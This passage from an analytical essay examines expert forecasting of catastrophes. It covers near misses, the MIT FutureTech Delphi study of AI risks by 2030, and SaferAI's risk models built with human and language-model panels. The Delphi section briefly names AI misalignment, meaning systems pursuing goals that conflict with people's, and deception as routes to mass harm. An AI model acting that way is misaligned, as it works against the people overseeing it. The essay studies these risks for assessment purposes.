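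The forecasts also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If 300 panels forecast the same 25 years of Soviet–American relations, there would be only one outcome to check them against. Asking one panel about 300 different disasters is better, but a nuclear war, a famine and a collapse of world trade could all result from the same crisis. If so, 300 forecasts may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

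The time that has passed gives almost no evidence about whether the ice-sheet estimate is accurate. If another panel had estimated 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent, and the risk were the same in each of the 200 years, the first 24 years without a collapse would favour the lower estimate by only 1.08 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because an ice sheet responds slowly and most of the risk probably lies in the later years.

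The bioweapons survey is more informative because some experts thought an attack was likely. A decade without an attack is about twice as likely if the risk was 1 per cent as if it was 50 per cent, and almost ten times as likely as if it was 90 per cent. Such a decade is therefore strong evidence against estimates near certainty, but it barely helps to distinguish 1 per cent from 5 per cent, a difference that could change a spending decision.

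### Near misses and precursors

Events that stop short of catastrophe are more common than catastrophes, so they can provide more data. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's argument that analysts should study near misses as well as what actually happened, because historical records are likely to contain too few very rare events.

Counting near misses works well for asteroids because geometry gives the ratio of misses to hits. A circle around the Earth with ten times its radius has a hundred times its cross-sectional area, so, ignoring gravity, about one in a hundred of the asteroids that cross the circle should hit the Earth. If astronomers saw 40 asteroids of a certain size cross it in a century, they could estimate 0.4 impacts per century, or a yearly probability of 0.4 per cent, without having seen an impact.

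Nobody knows the ratio for nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. A panellist who thinks most officers would have reported an attack could see this as a narrow escape and raise her estimate of the risk of war. Another could lower his estimate because he thinks Petrov's superiors would have waited for radar to confirm the attack, and so sees a system with several safeguards, of which one was enough.

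A partial solution is to break the estimate into steps. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman estimated the probability of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four events in a chain. Researchers can check the early steps. Suppose a panel expects a serious crisis every 20 years and gives each crisis a 1 in 10 chance of ending in war, which implies a 0.5 per cent chance of war per year. If 12 such crises happen in 60 years instead of three, the panel has underestimated their frequency by a factor of four. But the last step, the chance that a crisis ends in war, remains almost untested. Even if that chance is 1 in 10, there is a 28 per cent chance that all 12 crises end peacefully, so the record is consistent with that estimate and with much lower ones.

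The choice of evidence can also bias the result. Beard and colleagues report that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". An analyst worried about seeming complacent could pick the most frightening incidents from the same archive.

Nuclear regulators use precursors more systematically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a programme that examines incidents at reactors and estimates, for each, the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core. An analyst can add these probabilities and divide by the operating time:

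estimated rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / T

Here each c is the probability that one incident would have led to core damage, and T is the number of reactor-years. If 20 incidents in 2,000 reactor-years each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the estimated rate is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A panel that had estimated 1 in 10 million would need to explain why its figure was 100 times lower.

The result is only as accurate as the values of c, which come from models and judgement. An analyst who thinks that operators nearly always notice a fault in time will give every incident a low value, and the precursors will seem to confirm that the plant is safe. The result also depends on someone finding the incidents. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.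 Until then, the plant's record did not include the damage.

Near misses also change the risk of later accidents. After one is discovered, regulators order inspections at similar plants, which should make the same accident less likely, so the rate calculated from past precursors may be too high. The rate may be too low if operators instead conclude that the plant can survive anything.

Smaller disasters can also serve as precursors of larger ones. According to Beard and colleagues, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls by a fixed factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. If one attack per decade kills at least 10 people and the frequency falls tenfold at each step, an attack that kills at least a million will happen on average once every 100,000 decades. If the frequency falls by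 a factor of only 3.2, such an attack will happen about once every 300 decades. A short record of small attacks may not show which factor is right. Beard and colleagues report similar uncertainty about great magnetic storms from the Sun, whose probability one researcher placed "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

People will always find that human extinction has never happened, whether the risk was small or they were lucky, because no one could look back on an event that had killed everyone. Philosophers call this gap in the historical record the anthropic shadow. It matters less for the four disasters discussed here, since most would leave survivors to record them. A panel on human extinction can't treat human survival as evidence that the risk is low, but it can look for precursors that people would survive, such as smaller pandemics or accidents that someone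 stopped in time.

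## The 2025 Delphi study of catastrophic AI risk

In September 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland began a three-round Delphi study of the harm that AI might do by 2030. Their panel of 272 experts was far larger than the ones on war, ice and reactors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

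### The panel and its task

To qualify, panellists needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

The 24 risks came from an earlier project that grouped 1,725 risks from 74 lists. They range from discrimination and fraud to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's. Panellists rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

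For each risk, a panellist spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The researchers defined the levels in ten columns, of which the two easiest to compare are these:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
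| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The other columns cover harms such as damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. A panellist who put 20 points on level 5 was estimating a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not specify those efforts because a figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the panellists' estimates. They concede that panellists may have imagined different policies.

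The second round took place in October and the third in November. In all, 214 panellists (79 per cent) completed all three.

### What the panel estimated

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5. The top five scored between 3.44 and 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ much more.

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
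|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to do mass harm, for instance through deception or weapons design, whether because of misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

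Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Misalignment fell by 8 points to 9 per cent, which implies about 17 per cent under business as usual. That is well above the figure for false information, although false information ranks among the five most severe risks and misalignment does not.

The ranking differs because of how the researchers compute severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a panellist who puts 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent on the five levels:

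0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This counts the step from severe to catastrophic the same as the step from negligible to minor. A risk that will certainly kill a few dozen people scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing nothing or killing more than a million. For a government worried about the worst cases, the column showing the probability of catastrophe is more useful.

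Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe fell most for the risks where it had started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may have thought these risks easier to reduce or already partly under control, or that a high figure simply has further to fall. Comparing proportional falls reduces that last problem. The probability fell by 58 per cent for competitive dynamics, 44 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 39 per cent for power centralisation, so the panel apparently thought that modest policies could slow a race more easily than they could break up a concentration of power. One panellist wondered how much bias lay behind shifts of a round number, such as 5 or 10 points.

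All 272 panellists also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Concern about weapons and dangerous capabilities therefore extended beyond the panellists who claimed expertise on them, though this question did not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

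The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. On a five-point scale, its median rating for the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Its ratings for the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, were similarly high. Of 14 sectors of the economy, it considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

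### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

The weakest part of the study is its definition of a catastrophe, because the ten columns set very different thresholds. A panellist who gives a risk 20 per cent may be thinking of a plague or of a much less severe harm, such as a surge in online fraud. American regulators value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of over $10 trillion. The financial threshold is about a hundredth of that, roughly $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. Under infrastructure, the example of a catastrophe is several countries without power, but Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025 without any AI involved.

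Some of the sharpest objections came from the panellists, whose comments Saeri and colleagues print in a supplement. In several comments, panellists treat $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. One writes that AI-enabled financial scams have already passed it. Anyone who reads the threshold this way should put the probability of a catastrophe from fraud close to 100 per cent, while someone who reads it as a single disaster costing $100 billion could reasonably put it below 1 per cent. Averaging the two kinds of answer doesn't give the probability of either event.

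A second panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if most people were better off. The scale counts losses without subtracting gains. A third asked whether to count the total harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a kidney-function formula that underestimates how ill some patients are, so they wait longer for a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive test that those patients would never get, it is unclear how many deaths to blame on the formula.

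The researchers had noticed part of the problem before the first round. They tested the scale on six experts with a catastrophic threshold of $10 billion, then raised the threshold because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither, and one panellist asked where to put it. Saeri and colleagues also admit that "authoritarian lock-in", another example at level 5, might be as bad as 100 million deaths. They say that a study of 24 risks needs one scale for all of them, and that agreeing on a better one would require a separate Delphi study.

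That is a fair defence of the ranking, since the same loose threshold applies to every risk. It is less persuasive for the 10 per cent figures, which readers will take as the chance of something like a million deaths. A separate question about deaths alone would have shown how much deaths contributed to each figure.

### The pull of five boxes

Five answer boxes can lead panellists to start from 20 points in each, the partition effect described earlier. The two highest estimates, 21.5 and 21.0 per cent, are close to that equal share. Under the simple model given earlier, a panellist who gives equal shares a weight of one quarter will put at least 5 per cent on catastrophe whatever the evidence. The estimate for every risk was at least 5 per cent, even with mitigations.

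The panel did more than spread its points evenly, though. Putting twenty points in each box gives a mean severity of 3, and the top risks scored almost 3.5. For a panel that truly believed 1 per cent to answer 12 per cent, its answer would have to be a mix of that belief and an equal split, with nearly 60 per cent of the weight on the equal split. That seems too much for specialists.

But the pull towards equal shares may have been stronger for panellists who ruled out the bottom of the scale. Several argued that AI had already contributed to deaths, so "negligible" and "minor" were no longer possible. For disinformation, one put just 0.1 per cent in each of those boxes, citing lives lost in Russia and Ukraine. Panellists who reasoned this way had three boxes left to fill, and an equal split would put about 33 per cent in each.

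AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer, shows why the 5 per cent floor is hard to interpret. None of the ten columns covered harm to AI systems, and panellists disagreed about what they were rating. One was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no risk. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant, but they still count it among the 24 risks that stayed above 5 per cent.

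### Who answered

The researchers recruited panellists through invitations to people in their own database, nominations by colleagues, outreach through professional networks, and a public self-nomination form. They tracked responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people (20 per cent) completed the survey. The response rate is unknown for the other two routes, which supplied about 109 panellists.

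People who were more concerned about AI could have been more likely to work on AI risk, to answer the survey, and to choose to rate the risks that concerned them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the last two possibilities. They also accept that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, but argue that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That argument supports using specialists to rank the risks, but it gives little reason to believe that the probability of a particular risk is 20 per cent rather than 2 per cent.

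Many panellists also earned a place among the paper's 188 authors, which probably helped keep them in the study until the third round. All answers remained anonymous, and the five members of the core team, who analysed them, declared no competing interests. According to the paper, the study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis.

### Means, medians and disagreement

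The paper reports the catastrophe figures as means. Its confidence intervals show how uncertain the means are, but they don't show what a typical panellist thought. They do allow a rough calculation. For a mean of n answers:

standard deviation ≈ √n × (width of the 95% interval) / 3.92

If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise on dangerous capabilities answered, the standard deviation is about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5. Since nobody can answer below zero, many panellists must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks gives a standard deviation of 29 points and a mean of 21.0.

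The median depends on how the answers were distributed. If they followed a beta distribution (a common model for probabilities) with that mean and spread, the median for dangerous capabilities would be about 9 per cent, or about 12 per cent if only 95 of the 120 answered. So the typical specialist may have put the risk at roughly half the published figure. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can calculate the actual median and quartiles.

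As with any pooled estimate, the choice between mean and median depends on why some panellists gave high answers. In this study, some may have been counting ordinary cybercrime.

Small groups of raters add to the uncertainty. Only 34 panellists rated environmental harm. If they disagreed about as much as the raters of competitive dynamics, the 95 per cent interval would extend nearly 7 percentage points on either side of 12 per cent. A different sample could easily have left four or seven risks above 10 per cent with mitigations, instead of five. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not as an objective threshold, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

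The study set no consensus criterion for severity, on the grounds that the usual ones don't suit probability distributions, so it found no expert consensus on any of the catastrophe figures. The paper reports in its limitations that panellists "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The researchers did set a criterion for vulnerability and responsibility, but the paper gives two versions of it. Both require at least 90 per cent of ratings to lie within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60 per cent to fall exactly on the median, while the threshold in the supplement is more than 50 per cent.

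The study reports that the panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". It concludes that experts agree most about the extremes. Part of this difference may come from the consensus criterion. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that about half the panel or more answered exactly 5, whereas a median of 3 is possible with far fewer people answering 3. The 90 per cent rule, however, makes consensus harder to reach at 5 than at 3, because only ratings of 4 and 5 lie within one point of 5, whereas ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all lie within one point of 3.

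### What happened between the rounds

Between rounds, panellists received histograms of the panel's answers, the written comments with names removed, and summaries of those comments. A language model helped write the summaries. The supplement's example, a summary of comments on misalignment, begins with the panellists who expect serious harm and quotes their predictions. It mentions those who think current AI systems have no goals of their own only near the end. This order could influence someone who reads only the summary. Twelve of the original comments were available below it, and at least one panellist wrote a detailed answer to the sceptics.

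Some panellists changed their estimates because of what they read. One raised the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that severe accidents can often be traced to companies cutting corners. Others said they were keeping their estimates unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the severity estimates moved overall between rounds, so readers cannot judge from the report whether the Delphi procedure did anything a single survey would not have. Comparing rounds in the public data would also need care, because the researchers filled in each panellist's earlier answers to save time. Leaving an estimate alone took no effort, so an unchanged figure may reflect conviction or fatigue. Rationales were also optional, contrary to Rowe and Wright's advice.

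### Comparisons with other forecasts

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study does not claim these risks will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention now.

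As its one outside check, the paper describes the panel's judgements as broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with estimates from forecasting platforms, and cites a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support because "within an order of magnitude" of 20 per cent includes everything from 2 per cent to certainty. The events also differ, since the Metaculus question requires a thousandth as many deaths as the panel's but twice the financial loss.

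Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that forecasters in those tournaments were considering far larger disasters, with some 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. This difference could explain the whole gap. If the chance of a disaster falls tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, a 20 per cent chance of a million deaths corresponds to a 0.025 per cent chance of 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. But the panel's 20 per cent also includes purely financial catastrophes, and nobody knows how steeply the risk falls, so the tournament figures can't confirm or contradict the panel's estimates.

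### Eighteen risks at once

A reader who sees 18 risks at 10 per cent or more may want to know the chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10 per cent, it would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

If the risks overlapped completely, so that a smaller one never occurred without the largest, the chance of at least one occurring would equal the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. The study did not include a question about overlap, and its data are consistent with any value in the range.

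The categories probably overlap a lot. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, the deaths could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as the paper notes. If the developer had released the system too early to beat a rival, and no regulator had stopped it, the same deaths could also count under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". In Burnham's article, Slattery calls competition an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panellist gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure, reasoning that its consequences belonged under other headings.

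Disagreement between panellists has a similar effect to overlap. Suppose a fifth of the panel gives each of the 18 risks an independent 50 per cent chance, and everyone else gives them zero. The mean for each risk is 10 per cent. The pessimists think at least one catastrophe is almost certain, and the others think there will be none, so the mean answer to the combined question is 20 per cent. Averaging the estimates first and then combining the risks would give 85 per cent. As with the conversion of yearly risks to a century, each panellist's own estimates should be combined before averaging across the panel. The public data don't allow this, because panellists rated only some of the risks.

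In MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn that the figures are not independent and should not be combined into one. That rules out the 85 per cent total, but anyone who accepts the 21.5 per cent estimate for dangerous capabilities must also accept that the chance of at least one catastrophe is that high or higher.

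Overlap between the risks will also make it hard to score the panel's forecasts in 2030. The means imply that at least 1.8 of the 18 risks should lead to a catastrophe on average, however much they overlap. There is a 15 per cent chance that none does if the risks are independent, but that outcome would be unsurprising if they nearly always occur together. The study also names no judges and gives no method for counting losses, so people could still disagree about whether AI-assisted fraud had passed $100 billion.

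### Is the risk intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues claim that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The study's website, MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, extends the claim to "most established" frameworks. Both works that the paper cites for its claim concern American dams. One is the 2022 guidelines of the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, and the other explains the limits that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses.

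Dam engineers work with yearly probabilities. If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent over five years is:

1 − 0.9^(1/5) = 0.021

or about 2.1 per cent a year. The Bureau has long treated a yearly chance of dam failure above 1 in 10,000 as a reason to act, and the panel's figure is about 210 times that. The Bureau also looks at expected deaths, with a reference level of 0.001 a year. A 2.1 per cent yearly chance of a million deaths comes to 21,000 expected deaths a year, or 21 million times the level.

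The margin is so wide that the flaws in the panel's estimates hardly matter. To meet the same standard, the yearly chance of AI killing a million people would have to be below one in a billion, and the argument of Ord and colleagues implies that hardly anyone could justify such confidence. But the conclusion therefore depends very little on the Delphi study, since a panel estimate of 0.01 per cent would also have exceeded that limit.

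The result changes if the panellists were thinking of purely financial losses, because limits on expected deaths don't apply to them. A 2.1 per cent yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2.1 billion a year. Hurricanes cost the United States far more than that on average, and people tolerate them, although they also spend heavily on protection.

It also depends on which limit one uses. Dam agencies commonly cap the most exposed person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 10,000. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, 21,000 expected deaths a year come to about 1 in 380,000 each, well within that limit. Standards for expected deaths are stricter because they count everyone who could die, and a technology used worldwide exposes far more people than one dam. A panel's probabilities can't settle the political question of whether a standard written for a single dam should apply unchanged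 to a whole technology, which has its own benefits to weigh against the risk.

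## Estimating the steps of an AI risk scenario, with human and language-model panels

When a panellist on Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, readers could not tell whether they expected many attempts to do harm or a few that would be hard to stop. A panel can show which by splitting the scenario into steps and estimating each one separately. The facilitator then multiplies the estimates.

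*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could use to assess catastrophic risks. Delphi was one of three techniques Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended, because it combines different viewpoints, is forward-looking, can produce numerical estimates, and lets experts take part remotely and anonymously. They warned that even all ten techniques together would not be enough. They also encouraged companies to try cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how far events are correlated. A panel that multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps needs this information.

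### Multiplying the steps

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has since built risk models of this kind for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from three quantities:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose a panel studies one type of online extortion. It expects 200 attempts a year, a 5 per cent chance that each succeeds, and a loss of $2 million per success, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. The panel can also split the 5 per cent into steps. If half of the attackers get into a company's network, 40 per cent of those go unnoticed for long enough, and 25 per cent of those get paid, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

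Anyone who thinks $20 million is too low now has to say which number is wrong, and some of the numbers can be checked. If investigators count 2,000 attempts in a year, the panel was wrong about attempts, whether or not its other estimates were right. Murray and colleagues argue that even the total is easier to test than a verbal forecast. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and there is no rise at all, someone can look for the mistake, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong.

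But errors multiply along with the estimates. If all three of the panel's numbers are twice the true values, the final estimate is eight times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each number is equally likely to be double or half the true value, and the errors are unrelated, the final estimate will be off by a factor of eight in a quarter of cases and by a factor of two in the rest. On average it will still be almost twice the true value, because an estimate eight times too high raises the average far more than one eight times too low reduces it. Naming the steps can also shift the estimate, as the fault-tree experiments showed.

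Dependence between the steps can cause a larger error. Suppose half of the companies under attack have poor defences and half have good ones. Each of three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time against poor defences and 10 per cent of the time against good ones. Each step therefore succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 per cent. But all three steps succeed 73 per cent of the time against poor defences and almost never against good ones, so the true average is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high.

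The facilitator can avoid this mistake by asking how likely the second step is if the first has succeeded. In the example, the answer is 82 per cent instead of 50, because an attacker who has completed one step is probably facing poor defences. The third step has an 89 per cent chance if the first two have succeeded, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives the correct 36.5 per cent. But panellists still have to notice for themselves that success at one step makes the next more likely, and someone who thinks about each step in isolation will answer 50 per cent every time.

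The error grows when the probabilities are small. Six safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in a million if they are independent. But if a single fault, such as a power cut, has a one in 100 chance of disabling all six, they will all fail at least one time in 100.

### Ice sheets that melt together

A panel on sea level has tried to estimate such dependence directly. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published its results in 2019, and *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes how the panel worked. In 2018, 22 glaciologists each attended one of two workshops, in the United States or Britain. They estimated the separate effects on sea level of snowfall, meltwater run-off and ice discharged into the sea. They gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each effect in Greenland,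 West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates up to 2300 and under two levels of warming, which made 216 numbers per expert. They also answered 16 seed questions, and the organisers used the answers to calculate Cooke's performance weights.

To assess dependence, the organisers then asked how likely one process is to exceed its median if another exceeds its own median. They also asked this about the 95th percentiles. For example, if Greenland's discharge is extremely high, how likely is its run-off to be extremely high as well?

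If the two were independent, the answer would be 5 per cent, and both would be extreme in only one case in 400. If the answer is 40 per cent, both are extreme in one case in 50. The first question doesn't measure this, because two processes may be loosely connected in ordinary conditions and closely connected in extreme ones. Kurowicka and colleagues point out that the Gaussian model, the usual statistical model of dependence, treats the extremes as independent however strong the ordinary connection is.

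Including dependence made very high sea levels more likely. The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100, under strong warming, was above 2 metres, more than twice the highest value the UN's climate panel gave in 2013. Even this careful panel estimated only some of the connections in its model, because the organisers limited the experts' workload by asking about connections between ice sheets only for discharge in 2100 under strong warming.

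### Two groups with the same puzzles

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried out the method on one step of a scenario in which criminals attack a large company. They invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of the seven because they had misread what they were asked.

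The experts estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed in making malware with an AI model's help. Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance without AI at 25 per cent. To describe how capable the AI model was, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. They showed the experts five of the puzzles, from easy to hard, and asked them to assume, for each one, that it was the hardest the model could solve. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with the experts split into two groups for the discussion.

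The published answers give these averages:

| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30%, 28% | 42%, 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43%, 42% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% |

On the first puzzle, discussion corrected an apparent misunderstanding, and one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75 to 30 per cent. On the fourth, discussion widened the gap between the groups. Group A had concluded that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that tidy puzzles are weak evidence about messy real operations.

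Participants' answers to later puzzles were no longer independent, even before they discussed those puzzles. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the earlier discussion had persuaded them to consider how realistic the puzzle was rather than how hard. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time just because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues conclude that an AI model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise the criminals' chance of success to between 40 and 65 per cent. None of the five final answers on the hardest puzzle lies in that range. Three people said 70 or 75 per cent and two said 38, so the average represents nobody's view. A second workshop with more members like Group B could have reported almost no danger. The groups were tiny, but they had identical materials and instructions, so the result is discouraging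 for repeatability. The workshop did show that the experts disagreed about what a test score means for real crime, which harder puzzles would not settle.

### Fifty estimates per expert

SaferAI's larger study covers a whole scenario, in which criminals extort money from small companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. In each of two rounds, the nine estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 sets of answers. Each set contained a rationale as well as the range, best guess and stated confidence used in the procedure that Speirs-Bridge tested. Superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds.

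For each step, the experts estimated its chance of success, assuming the previous step had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this is as good as taking all the earlier steps into account, because an attack fails if any step fails. This holds if an attacker must complete every earlier step to reach the next one. If the three steps in the earlier example could happen in any order, this method would give 34 per cent instead of 36.5, removing most but not all of the error from ignoring dependence between steps.

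The study also combines each expert's own answers before averaging across the panel, which matters here as it did for the 18 AI risks. If one expert expects 10 attacks, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and another expects 100 with a 50 per cent chance, they expect 1 and 50 successes, an average of 25.5. Averaging the attacks and the chances separately, then multiplying them, gives 16.5, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attacks also thinks each is more likely to succeed.

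The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's assumed capability. Part of this difference may be because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. The resulting distribution of total losses was so skewed that its mean was higher than three quarters of the values. Much of the expected loss therefore comes from a few very high possible losses, which experts find hardest to judge. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating extreme losses separately in future.

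Some experts showed signs of fatigue or confusion. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value the sheet supplied for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts allowed for being in a minority and others hardly did. The researchers advise against using the exact results for decisions.

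### Simulated experts

A human panel like this takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used one for only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to act as five invented experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts also estimated the human panel's scenario. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Some of the simulated estimates also fell when the assumed AI became more capable, although an AI model that can solve more tasks should never be less useful to a criminal.

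In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI of late 2025 made attacks less damaging. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to rationales that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a technical flaw. The starting estimates had long upper tails, and the language model produced narrower ranges, which removed the tails and lowered the mean. Overconfident simulated estimates can therefore make a risk appear to shrink, and this false reduction is larger for risks that depend more on rare extremes.

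In 2026 two researchers, one of them a co-author of the SaferAI study, had language models run an entire Delphi. Each simulated panellist received a persona and an evidence sheet and produced an estimate with a rationale. Another copy of the model acted as mediator and summarised the anonymous answers without recommending a value. The panellists then revised or confirmed their estimates. Repeating the human panel's extortion study took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

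The researchers tested accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks for which others had already measured the success rates of many AI systems. The panel saw the descriptions and results of all the systems but one, and estimated the missing result. Its estimates correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two leading language models, and improved as the panel received more evidence. The ranges around the estimates were much less reliable, containing the true rate in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

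Memorisation alone doesn't explain the panels' accuracy. When the researchers asked the models for Cybench scores without supplying evidence, the average errors were 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the panels.

### Where human and simulated panels part

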